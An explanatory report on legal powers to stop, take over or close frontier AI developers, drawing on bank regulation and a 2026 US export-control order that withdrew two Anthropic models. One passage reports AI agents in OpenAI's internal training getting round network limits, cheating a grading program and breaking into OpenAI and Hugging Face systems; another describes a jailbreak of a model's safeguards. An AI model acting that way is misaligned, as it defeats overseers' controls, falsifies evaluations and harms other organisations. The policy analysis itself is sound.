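# Legal powers to halt or wind down an AI developer that breaks safety rules

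## What it means to halt, take over or wind down an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When such a company breaks a safety rule, a government may want to go beyond a fine and halt part of its work, take over its management, or wind it down, which means closing it in an orderly way. Regulators have long used such measures on banks but have barely begun to use them on AI developers.

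The safety rules are new. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counted three US states with laws on safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests its models for and how it will respond to them. It is even less settled who may stop a developer, and when. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no leading laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Yet ARI reported that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing model releases, without specifying its criteria.

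Any such rule has to define the companies it covers. ARI would cover a developer that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would base coverage on the company alone, and suggests as an illustration a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. It argues that a model's size is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for example, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics in 2024. Some dangers also don't come from a model at all, as when a foreign government steals an unpublished algorithm or an employee sabotages a safety system. An official trying to halt or seize a developer faces the same problem, because the company has several parts and controlling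 one does not give control of the others.

### The parts of a developer

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the models without having a copy. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models, and nobody can undo their release. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, lists weights and training data first among the assets a failed AI company leaves behind, and calls such assets "intangible, illiquid, and legally radioactive".

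Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, mostly belongs to companies other than the developer. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, shows this. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists the main suppliers as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The first three also invest in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic now plans data centres of its own, but its partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay rent. Several other companies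 could therefore switch off the machines that run Anthropic's models.

A developer's staff are harder to describe on paper than its other assets, and they cannot be seized. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to govern AI, described the assets of AI start-ups as mostly intangible or human capital (employees' skills). Much of what it takes to train a frontier model is skill of this kind, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running or why a training run has gone wrong. An official who takes over a developer becomes responsible for its payroll but cannot make employees stay or stop those who leave from taking their knowledge with them.

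Halting or winding down a developer also affects its customers, contracts and debts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which came to $16.28 billion, was from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic owes much of its compute spending whatever they do. Estimates of the total owed vary with what they include. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure, and Kahn gives as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

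### Four steps of rising severity

Most proposals for government action against an AI developer involve one or more of four steps, which vary in severity.

1. Stop one model. The developer withdraws a particular model, or holds back its release, and carries on with everything else. The US Commerce Department came close to this in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.
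2. Pause training or growth. The developer goes on selling what it has but may not build anything stronger. A regulator might, for example, forbid any training run above a set amount of compute until the company has repaired its security.
3. Take control of the company. Officials replace the people who run it. An administrator might dismiss the chief executive, for example, and decide who may open the file that holds the weights.
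4. Close the company. A court might dissolve it, for example, leaving an official to pay the creditors, let the staff go and choose whether to sell, store or erase the weights.

The usual tool for the two milder steps is a stop order, which legally requires a company to cease some activity but leaves its ownership unchanged. The order's scope depends on what counts as using a model. Developers use their models inside the company, often before any customer sees them, and a ban on sales does not stop that use. ARI cites evidence that a model can become dangerously capable while still in internal use, and wants any emergency power to cover development and internal use as well as release.

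The terms for taking control of a firm come from banking. In a conservatorship, officials run a firm to preserve and repair it. In a receivership, they run it to sell or close it. They may also set up a bridge company, a temporary firm that keeps essential services going. Officials need to know whom they are replacing, which is less obvious at some AI developers than at a bank. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a trust with no financial stake in the company that generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company that the seven co-founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. At Google, the frontier developer is one part of a corporation that also runs a search engine and an email service, so an order to take over "the company" would include those too.

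Nationalisation goes further than a conservatorship because the state becomes the owner. A milder version would leave ownership with the shareholders. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected partners as a concession that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. On that argument, a state could end up deciding who uses a model and who keeps it, without owning the company.

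Resolution is the official process for closing or restructuring a failed bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. A bank prepares for it by writing a living will, or resolution plan, which ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026) describes as its strategy for an "orderly resolution in the event of material financial distress or failure". Most of the law on closing companies is also about financial problems.

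### Breaking a rule and running out of money

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts and noncompliant when it breaks a rule. A company can be both, but neither implies the other, and an AI developer could easily be one without the other.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round the limits on their network access, cheated a program that was grading them, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This was a serious safety failure, but it had nothing to do with OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. Creditors who are paid on time have no reason to go to court over such a failure, so ordinary bankruptcy proceedings would never start.

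A regulator that waited for a wealthy AI developer to fail financially before stepping in could wait a very long time. In 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* judged that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt the AI start-ups of the day, with the possible exception of Anthropic, which could perhaps raise more money. But by 2026 Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, more than six times that liability, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus.

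A developer can also fail financially with models that threaten nobody, for example by losing its customers or signing for more compute than it can ever use. Some members of Congress worry about this kind of failure. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a nonbinding resolution against federal rescues of AI companies, under which failing firms would go through bankruptcy. The resolution concerns who pays if the AI boom ends badly, which is a different problem from a solvent developer with a dangerous model.

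A stop order that looks mild on paper could still force a company to close. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to stop selling its main models, customers could leave at once, and the company would still owe rent on its data centres. Forlini puts its compute costs at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $131 billion would cover them for more than five years without any revenue. However, the leases already signed will push those costs far higher, and a developer with smaller reserves might last only months.

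### Why banks are the usual comparison

People on several sides of the debate look to financial regulation. Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model for the outside evaluators it has promised to let into its offices, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. ARI wants a team of federal examiners patterned on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. It would resemble Finra, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

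Banks are a useful comparison because they fail suddenly and harm others when they do. Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, after its Swiss supervisor had voiced concerns for years. Smith (2026), who heads the Bank of England's work on resolution, explains in *Planning to fail* that the insolvency of a large bank during the global financial crisis would have caused serious trouble for many people, businesses and services, so governments felt they had no choice but to pay for rescues. The fear of wider damage remains. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, US regulators guaranteed even uninsured deposits (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Banks also provide services that cannot simply stop, because customers still need to draw their wages and pay their rent when their bank fails.

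Ball and Ramakrishnan see much of this in AI. They imagine hundreds of millions of people, firms and government agencies using a system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. A single successful attack on it could cause failures across the economy. They add that a bank's product can turn from safe to risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, whereas a pill usually stays the same after it leaves the factory. An AI model that its developer hosts and keeps changing is closer to the bank's product than to the pill.

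The likeness has limits, and three differences could undo it.

Taking over an AI developer may not give officials sole control of its model, because others may have copies of the weights. A bank's loans and accounts, by contrast, exist as legal claims in the bank's own records, so officials who take over the bank hold them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential case for regulating frontier models, counted rapid spread among the main obstacles. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that with an open-weight model, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Closed models are easier to deal with, but a developer that has ignored its security rules is also the one whose weights are most likely to have leaked before officials arrive.

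In the United States, a bank needs a charter to operate, and to take deposits from the public it generally needs government insurance that repays customers if it fails. Regulators can threaten to withdraw either. An AI developer needs neither. Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, needed no permission to train a model, so there is none to withdraw. Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences for frontier models in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers, for now, only to publish how they make decisions and who holds which powers. They would follow this with a contract giving an outsider the power to stop the developer, and then with a law. The contract has a precedent in banking. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's clearing house inspected its member banks and suspended or expelled those that fell short. But a contract binds only developers that sign it, and those most in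 need of supervision have the least reason to sign.

An AI developer's product may cause the harm people fear even while the company is financially healthy. Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that help a novice make a biological weapon, mount devastating cyberattacks or evade human control. Bank regulators give very high priority to keeping services running, which can be the wrong approach in these cases. A bridge company that kept serving a dangerous model for its customers' sake would also prolong the danger. But switching the model off without warning would hurt the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, much as a bank failure would. An official may have to choose between those harms with little evidence. For example, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

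## How regulators stop, seize and close a bank

American bank regulators' powers range from ordering a bank to drop one practice to seizing the whole bank overnight. Most of these powers come from federal statutes in title 12 of the U.S. Code. Section 1818 (cited as 12 U.S.C. 1818) covers orders against banks and their managers, and section 1821 covers takeovers. Three agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, supervises the other insured state banks and runs almost every closure.

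Regulators can use a manager's breach of a final stop order as grounds to remove the manager, and a bank's wilful breach as grounds to seize the bank. So even a bank willing to pay a fine and carry on has good reason to obey a mild order.

### Stop orders

The ordinary stop order for a bank is the cease-and-desist order under section 1818(b). An agency can seek one when a bank is breaking a law, a regulation or a written agreement with the agency, or when the agency has reasonable cause to think the bank is about to. It can also seek one against an "unsafe or unsound practice". Section 1818 does not define that phrase, so an agency can act against dangerous conduct that no specific rule forbids. The agency may also treat a bank as engaging in an unsafe practice if examiners rate its management, for example, as less than satisfactory and the bank does not correct the problem.

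The agency first serves a notice of charges that sets out the facts. A hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. If the agency finds the charges proved, it can issue the order, which takes effect after another 30 days. A bank that contests the charges can therefore usually delay an order for at least two months. If the bank consents, the order takes effect on the date stated in the order.

An order can forbid conduct and, under section 1818(b)(6), also require a bank to compensate people, limit its growth, sell a loan or other asset, cancel contracts and hire qualified managers subject to the agency's approval.

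For emergencies that can't wait two months, section 1818(c) provides for temporary orders, which take effect as soon as the agency serves them. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal district court to suspend the order. Unless the court does so, the order stays in force until the main case ends. If the bank disobeys, the agency can ask a court to enforce the order, and the court must do so if it finds that the bank disobeyed.

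The agency can normally issue a temporary order only if it finds that the bank's conduct is likely to make it insolvent, cost it a significant part of its assets or earnings, weaken it, or otherwise hurt its depositors before the main case ends. It can also issue one when a bank's records are too poor to show its financial condition. These tests concern the bank's finances or its depositors, not harm to the public. A version of section 1818(c) for AI developers would be of little use unless it covered danger to the public. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not have met the existing tests.

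### Removing managers

Regulators can also remove a bank's director or officer under section 1818(e), but the agency has to show three things. First, the person broke a law or a final order, took part in an unsafe practice, or breached a duty to the bank. Second, the conduct harmed the bank or put depositors' interests at risk, or the person gained from it. Third, the conduct involved personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, so an honest manager who made one bad judgement should be safe from removal.

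The manager gets a hearing, on the same timetable as a bank facing a stop order. If the agency thinks the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, it can suspend the manager immediately. The manager then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

Removal from one bank also bars the person from working at any other insured bank or credit union, or at the federal banking agencies, unless the regulators concerned agree in writing. No equivalent ban applies to AI developers, so an executive dismissed by one company for hiding test results could immediately join another.

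### A limit on growth: Wells Fargo

The best-known limit on a bank's growth followed misconduct at Wells Fargo, which was in no danger of failing. Its employees had, among other abuses, opened accounts that customers never asked for. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which American Banker's *Fed drops hammer on Wells Fargo as four board members ousted* put at $1.95 trillion in assets. The law firm Paul, Weiss called the action unprecedented.

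According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing its main risks and had not properly reported serious failures to its board. The cap on its growth was part of a cease-and-desist order that Wells Fargo consented to and that the Federal Reserve made every director sign. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, but could not grow until it had improved its governance and an outside reviewer had checked the work. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year, although Paul, Weiss noted that the order did not require it.

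The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reported that the bank's shares surged. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review, and said the repairs had taken nearly a decade.

The cap is an attractive model for AI because it put lasting pressure on the owners without cutting off customers, and officials could check compliance by looking at one number in the bank's accounts. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to total assets might be the amount of compute it uses for training. But the case also shows how slow repairs can be, even under pressure. ChatGPT is only four years old, and an AI developer that could not train a larger model for seven years would probably have very little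 left to sell, so the kind of cap this bank survived might force it to close.

### When regulators can take over

Officials can take control of a bank by putting it into conservatorship or receivership. Section 1821(c)(5) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lists thirteen grounds, and any one of them is enough for either.

| Ground in section 1821(c)(5) | Does it require insolvency? |
|---|---|
| (A) The bank owes more than it owns | Yes |
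| (B) Violations of law or unsafe practices have cost it a substantial part of its assets or earnings | No, but it must have lost a lot |
| (C) It is in an unsafe or unsound condition to do business | No |
| (D) It has wilfully violated a final cease-and-desist order | No |
| (E) It has concealed records or assets, or refused an inspection | No |
| (F) It will probably be unable to pay its debts or meet withdrawals | It must be short of cash |
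| (G) Losses have used up, or are likely to use up, nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of recovery without federal help | Nearly |
| (H) Violations of law or unsafe practices are likely to make it insolvent, weaken it, or seriously hurt depositors or the insurance fund | No, likely harm is enough |
| (I) Its board or shareholders consent | No |
| (J) It has lost its deposit insurance | No |
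| (K) It has too little capital and cannot or does not put that right, for example by filing an acceptable plan | No, but capital must be low |
| (L) It has far too little capital | No, but capital must be very low |
| (M) A court has found it guilty of money laundering or certain related crimes | No |

Grounds D, E and M depend entirely on conduct, so a profitable bank with plenty of capital can be seized for defying an order, refusing an examiner access or laundering money. An AI version of ground E would be especially useful, because a regulator cannot judge whether a model is dangerous if the developer refuses to let it inspect the model.

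Regulators have wide discretion, and they rarely seize a bank for misconduct alone. Wells Fargo's abuses were widespread, but the Federal Reserve responded by capping the firm's assets. Banks generally fail because their finances have deteriorated, according to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026), a law review article on the closure of large financial firms. The power to seize a bank for misconduct probably matters most as a threat that gets banks to comply with milder orders.

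The European Union has a shorter list. Under Article 32 of its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, authorities can resolve a bank only if it is "failing or likely to fail", no private rescue or milder supervisory step would work in time, and resolution is in the public interest. A bank can meet the first condition by running out of money, by needing exceptional state support, or by breaching, or being about to breach, the terms of its licence seriously enough to justify withdrawing it. If resolution is not in the public interest, a failing bank goes through ordinary national insolvency or winding-up procedures. As in the United States, a solvent bank can therefore count as failing because of its conduct, but only if the conduct puts its licence at risk, and AI developers have no such licence.

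### What a receiver can do

Regulators can seize a bank before it has a chance to challenge the seizure in court. Under 12 U.S.C. 203, the Comptroller can appoint a conservator for a national bank without prior notice or a hearing, and the bank then has 20 days to sue. A bank has 30 days if the FDIC appoints itself to protect its insurance fund. Courts have accepted this sequence for banks.

Once appointed, the FDIC takes over all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It can run the bank, merge it with another, or transfer any of its assets and debts without the other parties' consent, though a sale to an existing bank needs the approval of that bank's regulator. It can also set up a bridge bank to carry on the business until it finds a buyer.

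Under section 1821(e), the receiver can also cancel any contract or lease that it considers burdensome if doing so will help it wind up the bank's affairs in an orderly way. The other party can claim its direct losses but not lost profits. A landlord can claim unpaid rent up to the cancellation, but cannot enforce a clause that makes all the future rent due at once. An official with this power over Anthropic could cancel many of its leases, and the loss would fall on the companies building the data centres. Swaps and some other financial contracts are treated differently, and the other party can generally end them once the FDIC steps in.

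Under section 1821(j), with narrow exceptions, no court may restrain the FDIC in its work as conservator or receiver, so courts generally cannot halt a sale while a lawsuit is pending. A bank can still ask a judge to remove the receiver, and creditors can sue for money, but another company may own the branches by the time a judge rules.

In the half century before Congress created the FDIC in 1933, it took about six years to wind up a failed bank, and depositors got back only part of their money. Customers who knew this rushed to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble. The FDIC now typically takes over a failed bank on a Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning. By Zhang's count, 3,520 banks have failed since 1933. In about 71% of cases, another bank has bought the failed bank's assets and taken on its deposits.

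### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's closure shows how regulators' powers work in a crisis. The bank served technology companies, and many customers held far more than the $250,000 that deposit insurance covers. At the end of 2022 it was the sixteenth largest bank in the country, with around $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures*. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and in March 2023 its customers panicked.

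On the evening of Thursday 9 March, the bank told the FDIC that it had suffered a $42 billion run. S&P Global reported that the agencies worked through the night on a plan. On Friday 10 March, California's bank regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

The first plan protected only insured deposits. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the FDIC created a new bank, the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara, to hold them. Customers with larger balances would have had to wait for the FDIC to sell the bank's assets. By Sunday regulators feared that other banks would fail too, and New York officials closed Signature Bank that day.

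The FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. The law allows an exception when a failure threatens the whole financial system, if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's vote for it and the Treasury Secretary then approves it in consultation with the President. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception for Silicon Valley Bank on Sunday 12 March. The FDIC then moved all the deposits, insured or not, and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank it ran. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a living will the year before, but regulators did not follow it.

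Regulators also had to keep suppliers working, since a bank cannot serve customers without its software and payment companies. In a letter of 14 March, the FDIC (2023) said that the failed banks' contracts had moved to the bridge banks, and that suppliers were "legally obligated to continue to perform". An official running an AI developer would need the same power over the companies that own the chips it uses.

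On Sunday 26 March, the FDIC announced the sale of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank to First Citizens, a bank based in North Carolina. All 17 branches were to open the next morning as First Citizens branches, according to a law firm's summary of the deal, Cleary Gottlieb's *First Citizens Assumes All Deposits and Loans of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank* (2023). First Citizens bought $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. The FDIC kept about $90 billion of assets to dispose of later, agreed to share losses on some loans, and received an interest in First Citizens' shares worth up to $500 million (Fortune, 2023). It first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, the largest estimate for any such deal according to S&P Global's *Deal for failed Silicon Valley carries record estimated cost to FDIC* (2023).

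The process took 17 days. Depositors lost nothing, but many left. First Citizens took on $56.49 billion in deposits, about a third of what the bank had held at the end of 2022. Much of the money had gone before the seizure, but some customers evidently preferred not to stay at a bank run by regulators, even with a guarantee. An AI developer's business customers might well leave too if regulators took it over.

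### Very large financial firms

Section 1821 covers only insured banks. When the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers got into trouble in 2008, no regulator had the power to take over firms of that kind and wind them down. Congress responded in 2010 with Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which allows the FDIC to take over a failing financial company whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. A financial company must get at least 85% of its revenue from finance or be one of a few listed types, such as a bank's parent company, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not qualify.

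For most firms, using this power requires the agreement of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. Officials call these the three keys. They must consider whether the company is in default or close to it, whether ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage financial stability, whether a private rescue is possible, and how creditors and shareholders would be affected.

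If the company's board objects to a takeover, the Treasury Secretary petitions the federal district court in Washington, and the case stays secret until the court decides. Under 12 U.S.C. 5382, the judge may review only the Secretary's findings that the firm is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of it, and may reject them only if they are arbitrary and capricious. If the court does not rule within 24 hours, the government wins automatically. The company can appeal, but the takeover goes ahead in the meantime.

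The FDIC plans to seize only the parent company and let the subsidiaries keep operating under a new bridge company. Shareholders and unsecured creditors of the old parent would absorb the losses, and a special fund could lend the bridge company cash. This approach would not suit Google, because officials would want control of the AI unit and would have no reason to take over the parent.

No government has used Title II. Zhang thinks officials are unlikely to try an untested tool in a panic, when a mistake could put millions of people out of work and they could reuse the methods of the last crisis. The article proposes extending the system to somewhat smaller firms, so that regulators can practise when less is at stake. The bank failures of 2023 offer only limited support for Zhang's prediction. Title II does not apply to insured banks, so it could only have reached Silicon Valley Bank's parent,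 which went into ordinary bankruptcy a week after the bank failed. Still, Switzerland also did not use its planned resolution procedure when Credit Suisse collapsed that month. A power to seize AI developers would start out just as untested, and with so few frontier developers, regulators would have hardly any small cases to practise on.

### The charter, the examiners and the fund

Regulators can close a bank in a weekend because they arranged most of what they need years earlier. A bank accepts supervision when it takes its charter, and the authority that granted the charter can close it. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance for unsafe practices or breaking the law, after notice and a hearing, under section 1818(a). Existing deposits then stay insured for between six months and two years, but new deposits are not insured. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from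 taking new customers while giving existing ones time to move.

Federal examiners work year-round inside the largest banks and visit the others regularly. They see the loans, the accounts and the internal reports, and regulators can seize a bank that shuts them out. Knowing a bank's condition does not guarantee that regulators will act early, as Credit Suisse's Swiss supervisor showed. But officials could hardly have taken over Silicon Valley Bank the morning after the run if they had never seen its books.

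The insurance fund pays for all this. Banks finance the fund through regular charges, so the FDIC does not have to ask Congress for money when a bank fails. The U.S. Code generally bars the FDIC from using the fund to benefit a failed bank's shareholders. AI developers do not pay into a similar fund. An official administrator could pay for compute out of the company's sales and savings for a while, but if the money ran out, would have to ask Congress for more or switch the models off.

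## Powers to stop an AI model that exist today

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models in a single evening. It used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, which until then had affected AI almost entirely through chip sales. No American agency can seize an AI developer the way the FDIC can seize a bank.

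### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

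Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes, according to a person familiar with the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

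The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreign national was new.

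Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

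The order also applied inside the United States because, under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone.

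### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Export law fits model weights fairly well, since someone could copy them and carry them abroad. But a Fable 5 user in Toronto only sends questions and receives answers, without seeing the weights or code. The order is lawful only if that exchange counts as an export or a release of technology.

BIS's past positions, however, suggest that remote access is not an export. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a rule BIS issued in 2016, potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS power over remote access (CM Trade Law, 2026). The bill would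 hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

The department's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can give the technology away, answering questions might count as releasing it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version inside the United States as a deemed export.

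Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a different argument, that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, whether or not the model is. That would justify stopping dangerous answers, but it would justify stopping all answers only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably identify the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

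The second ground has a simpler weakness, because the rule on military intelligence names particular countries but the order covered people from every country. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

A court might never settle the question. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The company argued that the order went beyond the export statute and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic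 customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to strike down.

### The argument over the jailbreak

The government blames Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that it had not needed review by other departments, S&P Global reported.

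Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It added that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company later tested the claim about other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Opus 4.8 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

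Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because the company named the models. They could not do the same for the government's case, because the letter gave no reasons. Still, officials could reasonably worry that a minor bypass, though harmless in itself, might be a sign that a serious one exists, and these tests do not settle that. Fable 5's safeguards were the only thing between the public and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring recalls over narrow ones would stop all new releases.

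### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Notion, which makes software for organising work, disabled Fable 5 the same day and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to search their systems for tools that called the models automatically, since some firms might not know they were using them. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. IAPP reported that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

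The order did limited damage because it named only two models, so customers could switch to Anthropic's others, and because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. An order against the whole company would have left customers no other Anthropic model to use, and a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would have been much harder to replace overnight.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to them the next day.

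In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government early access to future models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. HSF Kramer observed that Anthropic had chosen to negotiate rather than sue. The outcome resembles Wells Fargo's consent order, but the Federal Reserve published that order, while Lutnick's letters were private and the public learned their contents largely through the press and Anthropic.

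### A fast order with no stated standard

The June order showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours if the developer obeys and has not released the weights. Anthropic turned the models off itself because it feared prosecution and had the technical means to do so. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, warns that action after a release will not always work, particularly with open-source models. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the letter on 12 June would have achieved almost nothing.

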